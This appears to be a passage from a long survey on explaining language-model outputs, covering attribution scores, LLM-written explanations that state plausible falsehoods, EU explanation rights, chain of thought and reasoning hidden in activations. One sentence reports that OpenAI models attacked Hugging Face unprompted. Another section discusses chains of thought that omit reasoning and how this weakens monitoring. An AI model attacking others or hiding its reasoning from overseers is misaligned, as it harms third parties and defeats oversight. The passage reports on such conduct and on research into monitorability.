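The developer remembers last month's scores, when "unfulfilling" was −2.5. That score would make the total −0.5, so the developer expected "negative". The explanation for the developer is "Last week's update changed 'unfulfilling' from −2.5 to −0.5." It replaces a false belief instead of adding a new one. Dominik and Drechsler write this replacement as B_A ⊕ X and call it a counterfactual explanation. It wouldn't help the visitor, because it doesn't give the score for "handsome". The visitor's explanation would work for the developer, but the developer already knows most of it, and it doesn't mention the update that caused the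 surprise.

Entailment alone is a low standard here too. "'Handsome' counts 2.0 and nothing else counts" also entails the label, and it is false.

Applying the pattern to NLP raises two practical problems. Dominik and Drechsler's explainer looks up its answers in a written specification of what the system should do. A trained classifier has no specification that lists its word scores or their equivalent, so the explainer must first find them by experiment. The explainer also needs to know what the explainee believes. A colleague can ask the explainee, but a program that serves thousands of visitors usually has to guess. Leue and colleagues' solution is to write for a typical member of a target group.

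### What different groups ask for

Calderon and Reichart sort the demand for explanations into four perspectives. From the *algorithmic* perspective, developers want to know why a model fails so that they can improve it. From the *business* perspective, companies want to comply with the law and to gain customers' trust in their systems. Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad" tool is meant to build that trust. The *social* perspective covers fairness and safety, and the *scientific* perspective covers researchers who use NLP to study other subjects.

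Scientists may explain a model mainly to learn about the people whose texts it processes. Calderon and Reichart mention a study that identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts by interpreting a model's representations of Facebook posts. Such work calls for global explanations, while a physician treating a patient needs an explanation of one prediction.

Regulators may not need reasons for individual outputs. For a system that processes credit applications, it might be enough to know that the model performs about equally well for two groups of applicants. Such a comparison could reveal a problem without showing its cause, which the developers would then have to find.

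End-users have a more immediate need to decide whether to rely on the output in front of them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the term *utility* for how well an explanation helps users achieve such a goal, and distinguishes it from faithfulness and plausibility. What is useful depends partly on expertise. Chappidi and colleagues cite a study in which users liked how quick and easy conversational explanations were, but some experts preferred to examine the data themselves.

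The people affected by a decision may never use the system. A rejected loan applicant deals with a bank, and a bank employee sees the system's output. An applicant who asks what would change the decision needs what Dominik and Drechsler call an action-oriented explanation, one that recommends actions. Leue and colleagues distinguish stakeholders, who have an interest in a system, from addressees, who receive explanations of it. Every addressee is a stakeholder, but an applicant can easily be a stakeholder who receives no explanation.

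Calderon and Reichart surveyed papers up to 2024 and found that the number on interpreting NLP models doubled after LLMs arrived. Natural-language explanations became much more common, appearing in nearly half of the papers from fields other than NLP. This category consists largely of text that the target system writes itself, so the trend fits Chappidi and colleagues' later finding that more papers use LLMs to explain their own predictions than those of other models. Researchers outside NLP also favoured SHAP and LIME, a method that approximates the model's behaviour around one input with a simpler model. Calderon and Reichart think this is probably because the software is easy to use. The figures therefore partly reflect convenience, and because they cover only researchers' choices, they provide little information about explainees such as loan applicants.

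### Whom the law obliges to explain

EU law gives some affected people a right to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), this must come from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. People can ask it for meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract because of the company's automated credit assessment. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that saying how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough,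 which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The scoring company had the duty to explain, although the phone operator had turned the customer away.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act places the duty to explain on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make a decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, affected people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. A bank might therefore be able to comply without describing how the model computed its output. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those in employment, education and access to essential services. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law doesn't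 already provide the same right.

In practice, nobody can use the right in Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, did not postpone Article 86. However, the final text of that law, published by the Council of the EU (2026), delays the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. No system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, according to a document from the negotiations, also published by the Council. Even after that, the Act will generally cover systems that were already in use only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

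## Putting measurements of a system into sentences

An organisation that has to explain a system's output needs evidence of how the system produced it. It can run tests on this target system, choose which results to report and write them up, a step researchers call verbalization. The explainer is external to the target system, so the explanation can draw only on what the tests reveal.

### What the tests measure

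Most verbalizations start from an attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The simplest way to get one is deletion. In the invented figures for the review fragment, deletion gave "best" a score of 0.33 and "unpredictable" 0.08. A program can report these scores as "The label rests mostly on 'best' and a little on 'unpredictable'."

Deletion works without access to the inside of the system, but it produces ungrammatical texts such as "The year's and most unpredictable comedy", and the broken grammar may cause part of the drop. Another problem, noted in *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), is that a large language model may keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been deleted, because it can fall back on what it learned in training.

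Gradient methods leave the text intact and measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. When the model is nearly certain, small changes hardly matter, so an important word can have a small gradient. Integrated Gradients addresses this by moving gradually from a neutral input x′, such as a blank text, to the real input x and averaging the gradients on the way. For the i-th number in the input and the model's output F, the score is:

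(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path from x′ to x

A word's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers, and the scores of all the words add up to F(x) − F(x′). For the fragment, the matching sentence would be "Compared with a blank text, 'best' did most to raise the probability of 'positive'."

LIME, the local surrogate method, deletes many random combinations of words, records the outputs and fits a simple model to them. This model usually adds up a weight for each word. SHAP estimates each word's Shapley value, which is the word's average contribution over all the sets of other words that could be present.

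If only "best" and "unpredictable" can be removed, the invented probabilities are 0.91 with both words, 0.58 without "best", 0.83 without "unpredictable" and 0.41 without either. Removing "best" lowers the probability by 0.33 when "unpredictable" is present and by 0.42 when it is absent, and the average, 0.375, is its Shapley value. For "unpredictable", the two drops are 0.08 and 0.17, so its Shapley value is 0.125. The Shapley values add up to 0.50, the whole drop from 0.91 to 0.41, whereas the deletion scores (0.33 and 0.08) fall 0.09 short of it. An explainer using deletion would write that "best" counted about four times as much as "unpredictable", and one using Shapley values would write "three times".

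A counterfactual reports a change to the input that would have changed the output. A program can search for one by trying the smallest edits first. No single deletion flips the label here, but deleting both words does, so the explanation reads "Without 'best' and 'unpredictable', the label would have been negative." Anyone with access to the classifier can check this by running it on the shorter text. Counterfactuals can also be baffling. A visitor who reads that replacing "best" with "finest" would turn the label negative, as in the Mediators proposal, will probably want to know why that swap matters.

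The evidence can also come from the training data. A training example is influential if the classifier would have behaved differently without it. The direct test is to remove the example and retrain. If the probability for the fragment then fell from 0.91 to 0.89, the sentence would be "The classifier is slightly more confident because its training data included 'a delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy'." Retraining for each of several thousand examples is slow, so researchers usually estimate influence from gradients or look up the most similar example. A similar example may have made no difference to the classifier, so finding one justifies only the weaker sentence "The training data contains a similar review, also labelled positive."

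### One label, from scores to sentence

The following scores are invented and extend the earlier deletion figures to all eight tokens.

| the | year | 's | best | and | most | unpredictable | comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.01 |

A negative score means the word counted against the label. Removing "comedy", for example, would raise the probability from 0.91 to 0.92. The separate scores already understate how much "best" and "unpredictable" matter together.

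Next, the program has to choose which words to mention. Coverage is one measure of how much a choice preserves. It is the sum of the scores mentioned divided by the sum of all the scores, ignoring minus signs. "Best" alone covers 0.33 of 0.45, or 73%, and adding "unpredictable" raises this to 91%. Adding "most" would raise it to 96%, but a plain list of three words would make "most" look as important as "best". The two-word explanation omits the only evidence against the label, which is harmless here but would not be for "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama".

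A template is a sentence with blanks. A completed one might read "The words 'best' and 'unpredictable' were most important for the label 'positive'." This is correct, but it leaves out that one word counted four times as much as the other.

A language model asked to make the template friendlier might write "The classifier chose 'positive' because the critic calls this the year's best comedy and enjoys its surprises." This reads better, but it brings back "year", which hardly counted, and presents "comedy" as a reason for the label when that word counted slightly against it. It also adds the critic's enjoyment of surprises, which appears in neither the scores nor the review.

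### Templates and language models compared

Some tools use a language model only for this last step because their designers don't trust it with the others. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, uses one to put SHAP and other scores into words but never prompts it to say why the classifier chose a label. The toolkit's example is "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", which a classifier mislabeled.

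Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, tested how well such texts work. Their study, whose final version appeared in 2023, explained the predictions of BERT, an early transformer. One version of BERT labelled film reviews positive or negative, and another sorted news articles into four topics. Integrated Gradients supplied the scores, which participants saw in one of four forms:

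- a heatmap that coloured each word by its score
- words picked out by a separate trained model (for the reviews only)
- a template sentence
- a text written by GPT-3.5

For the templates, a program moved a window along the text and kept groups of words with high average scores, since phrases tend to mean more than single words. GPT-3.5 received the predicted label and the whole text with a score after each word, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)". The researchers then removed the label from GPT-3.5's answers so that they wouldn't reveal it.

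Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read texts with these explanations, guessed BERT's label and rated the explanations from 1 to 7. Feldhus and colleagues also trained a second language model, T5, to guess the label from the explanation alone.

| | Heatmap | Picked words | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: people's correct guesses | 90.8% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
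| Same, where BERT was wrong | 74.5% | 58.4% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| Reviews: ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News: people's correct guesses | 79.8% | – | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News: ease of understanding | 5.02 | – | 4.90 | 5.77 |
| Reviews: T5's correct guesses | – | – | 94.3% | 81.3% |
| News: T5's correct guesses | – | – | 91.9% | 69.2% |

People clearly found GPT-3.5's texts the easiest to understand, but it is less certain that they learned more about BERT from them. GPT-3.5 did best on the reviews and worst on the news. Its lead on the reviews that BERT got wrong may partly reflect hints, because in 55% of those cases it wrote that the prediction looked doubtful. With only two labels, a participant who has read an enthusiastic review can use that remark to guess BERT's prediction correctly. T5 did much worse with GPT-3.5's texts than with the templates, and Feldhus and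 colleagues saw this as confirming their doubts about how faithful those texts were.

Feldhus and colleagues distinguish whether the scores reflect the model from whether the text reflects the scores. Text from the templates reflected the scores by design, but GPT-3.5 sometimes named low-scoring words as important and left out high-scoring words that seemed unintuitive, such as function words. In one review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It also confused negative scores with negative sentiment, explaining a negative label by "high negative importance scores" when such scores count against the label. It interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of the texts about reviews, but in all of those about news, where no label is called "negative".

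Participants nevertheless wanted some of what GPT-3.5 added. They rated associations and summaries as useful and numerical scores much less so. They also found the templates more concise. Generating the templates for 25,000 reviews took under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

### Plausible falsehoods

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but the problem persists. Herrewijnen and colleagues, citing work by Serafim and others, warn that language models can distort accurate results by reading too much into them, omitting causes or inventing new ones. They write that when the stakes are high, a fluent but distorted explanation may be worse than none.

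*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measured this with five newer language models. The target systems used tables rather than text to predict, for instance, whether an applicant would repay a loan or a student would fail. The study used 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets. For each decision, each language model received the person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values, then wrote an explanation for that person.

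The models usually copied the facts correctly but had more trouble stating whether a feature helped or hurt the person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this direction right for 98.6% of features, GPT-4.1 for 94.4%, and GPT-4o mini for only 71.2%. Most errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call *plausible falsehoods*, statements that sound reasonable but contradict the scores. In 86% of the direction errors, the language model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad decision.

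In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini's explanations reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, citing a link between longer experience and stability and commitment. In another dataset, all three main features sometimes pointed towards a student passing even though the overall prediction was a fail. Explanations from two models then included made-up problems, stating that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

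GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men, because more women than men had one to five years of experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences of this kind in accuracy.

Plausible falsehoods are especially damaging for someone looking for faults. For the review of the car with unpredictable brakes, the scores would show that "unpredictable" counted as praise. A language model may draw on its training data about cars and write instead that "unpredictable" counted against the label, hiding the fault the developer needs to find.

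### Checking the text against the scores

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting the instructions, requiring a fixed output format and adding a verification step. Verification has been the easiest of these to automate, because the text can be checked against the scores. MAINLE, a system by Serafim and colleagues, divides the writing among four language-model agents, but none of them checks for errors and corrects them.

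*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a loop for checking and revising explanations of SHAP values. One language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from a finished explanation. An ordinary program compares these with the SHAP table and lists any mismatches, and a language model revises the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of unfaithful explanations fell from 30 out of 100 to 3 within three rounds. Adding a critic that explained how to fix each error did not help that model, which was left with 8 or 9 unfaithful explanations. When another agent prompted for smoother prose, the order of feature importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

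The loop can detect errors only in the information it extracts. If an explanation gives no exact value for a feature, He and Martens count the value as correct, so vague wording passes. The explanation "'Unpredictable' helped because audiences enjoy surprises" would also pass the three checks, since the rank and direction are right and only the reason is invented.

The loop also cannot detect a bad score. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a model with the effects of altering those features. In one set-up, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of a feature's effect and close to zero for its direction, so a language model that accurately reported the directions the scores gave would still mislead its readers.

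### Building the evidence into the writing

Two systems feed measurements to a model while it explains its own prediction, rather than giving finished scores to a separate writer. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes both as chapters.

The first is G-TEX, which Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) present in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*. It has four steps:

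1. Train a model to predict labels only.
2. Use its attention weights to find the most important words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases.
3. Turn these into a graph, with the words as points and lines joining those that belong together.
4. Add a layer that passes information along the lines, and train the model to produce both a label and an explanation.

For the review fragment, a line between "best" and "unpredictable" would let the two words' activations influence each other directly. This is meant to make the explanation more likely to mention those words.

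Yuan and colleagues tested this by inserting random adjectives into the input. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the adjective changed the label and the new explanation didn't mention it. In natural language inference, the failure rate with the model T5 was 17.7% after ordinary training, 13.2% when the input also listed important words taken from phrase pairs, and 10.1% with the graph. In another task, spotting which of two statements defies common sense, a graph of single words cut failures from 69.0% to 57.5%, but a graph of word pairs raised them to 76.9%.

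The best kind of evidence thus depends on the task, and even the best kind gave unfaithful explanations in most common-sense cases. Another weakness of the design is that the attention weights come from the model trained in step 1, while the label and explanation come from the model trained in step 4, which may rely on different words.

The second system, CLUE (Sun et al., ACL 2026), explains why a model is unsure about a claim, measuring uncertainty as entropy. CLUE finds phrases in the claim and the evidence that the model's attention links strongly. GPT-4o then marks each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The model being explained receives the three most important pairs and writes the explanation. An invented example for the claim "The film was a commercial success" is "The model is unsure because 'sold out on its first weekend' supports the claim, but 'never recovered its budget'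 contradicts it."

A stronger version also changes the model's attention while it generates text. In 100 attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention layer), this version divides the weight of every word outside the chosen phrases by 100, then rescales the weights.

To test CLUE, Sun and colleagues inserted random words and checked whether explanations were more likely to mention the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. Across three models and two datasets, the correlation between being mentioned and changing the uncertainty was always negative with ordinary prompting (−0.13 to −0.03) and always positive with the stronger version of CLUE (0.02 to 0.10). The improvement was consistent, but the explanations only went from slightly misleading to barely informative. They also mentioned at most 44% of the phrase pairs supplied. GPT-4o determines what counts as a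 conflict, so part of each explanation's content comes from GPT-4o, and the target system may have processed the phrases differently.

Twelve people ranked three explanations of each claim, one from ordinary prompting and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68%. These figures are close to the 67% expected from random rankings, since two of the three explanations came from CLUE. People slightly preferred the CLUE version without changes to attention, although it was less faithful.

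### When the system is a pipeline or an agent

Word scores explain what one model did with one input, but many systems have several steps. Suppose the film site's software collects reviews, translates some of them, cuts each one to its first eight tokens and passes the result to the classifier. The full review reads "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy, until its dreadful second half". The scores for "best" and "unpredictable" would be accurate, but they wouldn't explain why the site tagged a mixed review as positive. The missing sentence would come from a record of the run: "The classifier received only the first eight tokens of this review."

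Provenance records list the data sources, the processing steps and the order in which they ran. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo et al., 2025) calls explanations based on these records *trace-based* and distinguishes them from *feature-based* explanations, such as word scores. Raw records are usually too detailed for users, so Kalo and colleagues built a chatbot that puts them into words.

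The chatbot explains a system that learns to describe a category from examples. For "Oscar-winning actor", the record included Meryl Streep as a positive example and Harrison Ford as a negative one. When a simulated user asked about actors with an Oscar for something other than acting, the chatbot replied that the record didn't cover this, a restraint that the narrators of SHAP scores often lacked.

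Kalo and colleagues had language models play six types of user and had another model grade the conversations from 1 to 5. Average grades ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 for correctness and from 3.0 to 4.0 for depth. No people took part, so the grades provide little evidence about how well the explanations would serve real users.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a search engine, and the record of its run is a log of calls and results. An explainer could take "The agent searched for the film, found an average rating of 8 out of 10 and then labelled the review positive" straight from the log. Saying that the agent chose the label "because it found a high rating" would need more evidence, since the log shows the order of events but not whether the rating affected the label. The developer could test this by changing the rating to 3 and running the agent again.

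## Systems that write explanations of their own answers

An external explainer can base its explanation on deletion tests and run logs. A target system that produces text can also write its own explanation along with its label. Whether this self-explanation could be related to the label depends first on when the system wrote it.

### Three orders of label and explanation

Let x be the review, y the label and e the explanation. A system that produces both gives every pair of label and explanation a probability, p(y, e | x). Its designers can build it in three ways:

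- *Explain, then predict:* p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)
- *Predict, then explain:* p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)
- *Both jointly,* from an internal state h that the system computes from x: p(y, e | x) = p(y | h) · p(e | h)

The first two equations hold algebraically for any system. They are informative only when each factor stands for a step that the system actually carries out, with everything to the right of the bar as its input.

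When the system predicts first, the explanation cannot influence the label, because the label is final before the system starts writing the explanation. The label is then part of the input for the explanation, so it influences what the system writes. The explanation may still be accurate, just as people can sometimes say correctly why they did something.

In the joint design, the explanation cannot have influenced the label either. The two tend to agree because they share a cause, like "best" and exclamation marks in the reviews of enthusiastic critics. (Some systems write label and explanation as a single string of text, and then the word order decides. "Positive, because the critic praises it" is a case of predicting first.)

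A system can use its explanation to reach the label only if it writes the explanation first, and even then it may not use it. The invented figures below describe two systems that read the comedy fragment and write one of two reasons.

| | "The critic calls it the year's best comedy" | "'Unpredictable' suggests an uneven film" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing this reason | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
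| System 1: probability of "positive" after it | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| System 2: probability of "positive" after it | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Both systems write the same reasons equally often and label the fragment positive equally often, but the label depends on the reason only in System 1. A developer can detect this difference by replacing one reason with the other and letting the system continue. This is a fair test for a language model because the model computes the next word from the text it receives, regardless of who wrote that text.

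In a stricter design, the component that predicts the label receives the explanation but not the review, so the second factor becomes p(y | e). The review can then affect the label only through the explanation.

### e-SNLI and training on human reasons

The e-SNLI dataset made such systems common. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes it and the models trained on it. The dataset adds about 570,000 human-written explanations to an existing dataset for natural language inference. Annotators saw two sentences and the correct label, marked the words they considered essential, and explained why the label was right. For example, one annotator explained that "A woman is walking her dog in the park" entails "A person is in the park" because a woman is a person and anyone walking in a park is in it.

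Camburu and three colleagues published the dataset in 2018 and tried two of the orders. In their predict-then-explain model, one network turned the sentences into numbers and chose a label, and a second network used those numbers and the label to write an explanation word by word. Their explain-then-predict model used the strict design, in which the network that chose the label received only the explanation.

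They then read the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, counting only pairs the model had labelled correctly. About 35% of the explanations were correct when the model predicted first. When it explained first, 50% were correct in a simple version and 64% in a version with attention, but label accuracy fell from 84% to just under 82%. The predict-then-explain model labelled the pairs about as well as a model trained without explanations, and Hase and Bansal later reported a similar result for explanations used as training targets.

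A correct explanation, in this count, is a good reason for the label. Whether it was the model's reason is a separate matter, and the training does nothing to make it so. Leaving out the weights that balance the two parts, training a predict-then-explain model means lowering this quantity:

L = −log p(y\* | x) − Σₜ log p(e\*ₜ | x, y\*, e\*₁ … e\*ₜ₋₁)

Here y\* is the correct label and e\*ₜ is the t-th word of the annotator's explanation. The first part rewards the model for predicting the correct label, and the second for producing the annotator's words. Neither part measures how the model found the label.

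Suppose the developers of the hypothetical classifier that relies on "year" and ignores "best" now train it to explain itself. An annotator has written "Calling a film the year's best comedy is praise." The classifier lowers L by learning to write that sentence. If it instead gave its actual reason, "The text contains the word 'year'", L would go up. Better training data wouldn't help, because annotators can only give their own reasons.

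Camburu makes the same point more cautiously, writing that explanations with correct arguments "might not faithfully reflect the decision-making processes of the model". One sign of a problem was that a leading model trained on e-SNLI could produce contradictory explanations about the same image, for example that it contains a dog and that it does not.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

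Large language models made the special training optional. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha, 2022) still classed natural-language explanations as model-specific, meaning they rely on the internals of a particular kind of model. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) described explanations that anyone can get by prompting a language model, without changing its architecture or parameters.

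In the simplest setup, the model predicts first and explains second. It labels a review "positive", the user types "Why?", and the model continues a text that now contains the review, the label and the question. If someone changed "positive" to "negative" in the transcript before asking, nothing in the text would mark the change, and the model might well justify a label it never produced.

While it writes the explanation, the model can attend to the same activations for the review's words that fed into the label, which may give it real information about its decision. Researchers have trained models to describe such activations, but a model asked an ordinary "Why?" doesn't have to use them. Another language model, given the same review and label, could write an equally good explanation without having made the decision.

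A prompt can also ask for the reason before the answer, such as "Explain what this review conveys, then give a label." The reason can then affect the label, as in System 1. But the activations may already favour "positive" by the end of the review, and the reason may match that label without affecting it.

### The design choices in a prompt

Nejadgholi and colleagues group the choices other than timing under context, generation and presentation, and evaluation. Their taxonomy covers explanations that a model writes for single outputs after the decision, but leaves out systems that predict and explain jointly.

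The context includes the task, the kind of data, the audience and the goal. The audience can be any of five groups: creators of the system, operators who feed it inputs, executors who act on its outputs, people whose data went into its training, and examiners such as auditors. On the film site, the developer is a creator, and a visitor deciding what to watch is an executor. The site might make these choices for them.

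| Choice | For the visitor | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn about the task: what in the review counts as praise | Understand the model, or detect its errors |
| Input to the prompt | The review and its label | The same, plus edited versions of the review and their labels |
| Interactivity | None | Follow-up questions |
| Output type | A short narrative | Counterfactuals |
| Presentation | One plain sentence | Text next to a control for swapping words |

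The goal of the explanation matters most here because it changes what needs to be explained. Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for anomalies in drone pictures, such as a bus on a bike path. An operator wants to know why the bus's behaviour is abnormal, while a developer wants to know how the model detected it as abnormal. A language model can answer the operator from general knowledge about buses and bike paths. That answer may be useful to the operator even if the detector reacted to something else, but it would then mislead the developer.

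The taxonomy lists 15 desirable properties for evaluating explanations. Six concern content, such as correctness and consistency, four concern presentation, and five concern the user. Few explanations have *translucence*, which means making the explanation's own limitations clear. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that prompted explanations tend to be more plausible than faithful. They treat faithfulness as necessary for every audience but leave it to others to work out how to guarantee it.

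### Chain of thought

A chain of thought also comes before the answer, but its purpose is to serve as a memory. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to output a token, so it writes an intermediate result, receives it back as input and continues from there. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to the working that people jot down for a hard maths problem.

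At first, people elicited such reasoning with prompts. Companies now train models to produce it through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training reinforces whatever led to good results. OpenAI tries to reward only the outcome, not the reasoning text. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues that if training never grades the reasoning, it gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. This is nearly the opposite of training on e-SNLI, where the annotators' wording was the target.

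Researchers disagree to some extent about whether a chain of thought is an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* counts it as one of three forms of explanation, alongside highlighted words and natural-language explanations. Nejadgholi and colleagues exclude raw reasoning traces from their definition because such traces aren't centred on communicating with a user. In Calderon and Reichart's terms, a chain of thought is closer to extracting an insight than to communicating one.

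Investigators have used models' chains of thought as explanations of their behavior. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

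Ordinary users rarely see a model's reasoning text. OpenAI has hidden it since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki says the main reason is to avoid pressure to make the text presentable, and a secondary reason is to stop competitors from training their models on it. Users typically get a model-written summary instead.

The difference matters to a visitor who asks why the model labeled the comedy fragment positive. Suppose the reasoning text reads "'best' is strong praise; 'unpredictable' could go either way, but for a comedy it is probably good; positive", and the summary reads "Weighed the critic's praise." The label may have depended on the reasoning text, but it can't have depended on the summary, because the model never received the summary as input. The summary can explain the label only if it is faithful to the reasoning text and the reasoning text is faithful to the computation.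 The reply may contain another account of the reasons, which the model wrote after it finished reasoning.

### When the written steps explain the answer

A chain of thought can explain an answer only if the answer depends on the written steps. Suppose a film has scores of 3 out of 4, 8 out of 10 and 60 out of 100, and a site asks a language model whether the average is above 70%. The model writes "75%, 80%, 60%; the average is 71.7%" and answers yes. A developer then changes 80% to 50% in this text, which lowers the average to 61.7%, and lets the model continue. If the answer changes to no, it depended on the steps. If the answer is still yes, the model may have worked it out from the original scores, or it may have noticed the false figure and corrected it.

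Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its text. The first is necessity, which applies when a task takes more successive steps than the model can perform without writing anything down. The second is propensity, a tendency to write out reasoning even when the model doesn't need to. Only necessity guarantees that the answer depends on the text. Small classifiers can label the sentiment of eight tokens without writing any steps, so a chain of thought about the comedy fragment is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer than one about a long calculation.

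OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an example of each situation. In one test, the model had to solve a physics problem while alternating upper-case and lower-case letters in its reasoning. The text looks absurd, but it contains the full calculation that leads to the answer. In another, the model had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer, so something other than the written text produced that answer.

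Answers can also depend on something that the reasoning steps omit. In some of OpenAI's tests on health questions, changing the input shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that appeared unrelated to the change. Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than its predecessor's did, so the hidden chain of thought does not always reveal more than the final answer.

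Even a chain of thought that fully determines the answer explains only part of the model's behaviour. In the equation for explaining first, it accounts for the factor p(y | x, e) but not for p(e | x). For example, a model might write "'Unpredictable' is praise, so the review is positive" about the car with the unpredictable brakes. The label follows from that sentence, but the developer needs to know why the model wrote that "unpredictable" is praise, which the sentence doesn't explain.

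### Reasoning outside the text

All language models perform computation between one token and the next, so some of their reasoning has always happened outside the text. Researchers use the word *neuralese* for the extreme case, in which a model does most of its reasoning in activations that people can't read.

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make OpenAI's next model reveal less of its "thinking". The technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, runs some layers several times before the model outputs a token. A 30-layer model that runs every layer twice performs as many successive steps as a 60-layer model, with half the parameters. The results of the first pass exist only as activations. According to Kahn, OpenAI uses the method in part of Astra's architecture.

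Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. As Hashim points out, this would mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than that other companies might copy the method and extend it until the reasoning steps became completely opaque.

Depth limits how many steps a model can take in a row, but not how much each step achieves. With reasoning switched off, Astra completed a much larger set of tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate number as the answer. OpenAI's system card cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which suggest that the length of task the model can handle without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. (OpenAI had no plans to offer this setting to customers.)

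The architecture is probably not the only cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with some architectural changes, but also with a base model that is better at predicting text. If that holds, the written steps will become less necessary as models improve, whether or not they use loops.

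Astra's chains of thought were also shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly empty. Its long ones were mostly as informative as Sol's, with a few exceptions such as the health questions. Astra was also far better at following instructions about the form or content of its chains of thought. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it did so in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. Astra could write about the desk and the mug because the question needed no written reasoning.

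It may be possible to train models in the other direction. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for chains of thought that are informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much knowing the chain of thought reduces the entropy of the output. In the invented example, the label has an entropy of 0.66. Knowing the reason lowers this to an average of 0.42 in System 1 and doesn't change it in System 2, so the training would favour System 1.

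Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, such as through training that shortened them, and all three improved. In models without this problem, the chain of thought became more relevant to the final answer. However, a chain of thought can earn a high reward without explaining the answer. For example, "I will answer 'positive'" predicts the label perfectly but gives no reason for it.

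## Describing a model's internal states in words

A chain of thought omits whatever the model computed only in its activations. Since 2023, researchers have built explainers that describe activations in words. The explainer is usually another copy of the target system, and it explains an activation or a component of the model. For the comedy fragment, it might write "praise in a film review, with a superlative". This describes what the model represents at one layer, which may or may not be why it chose "positive".

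### One feature at a time

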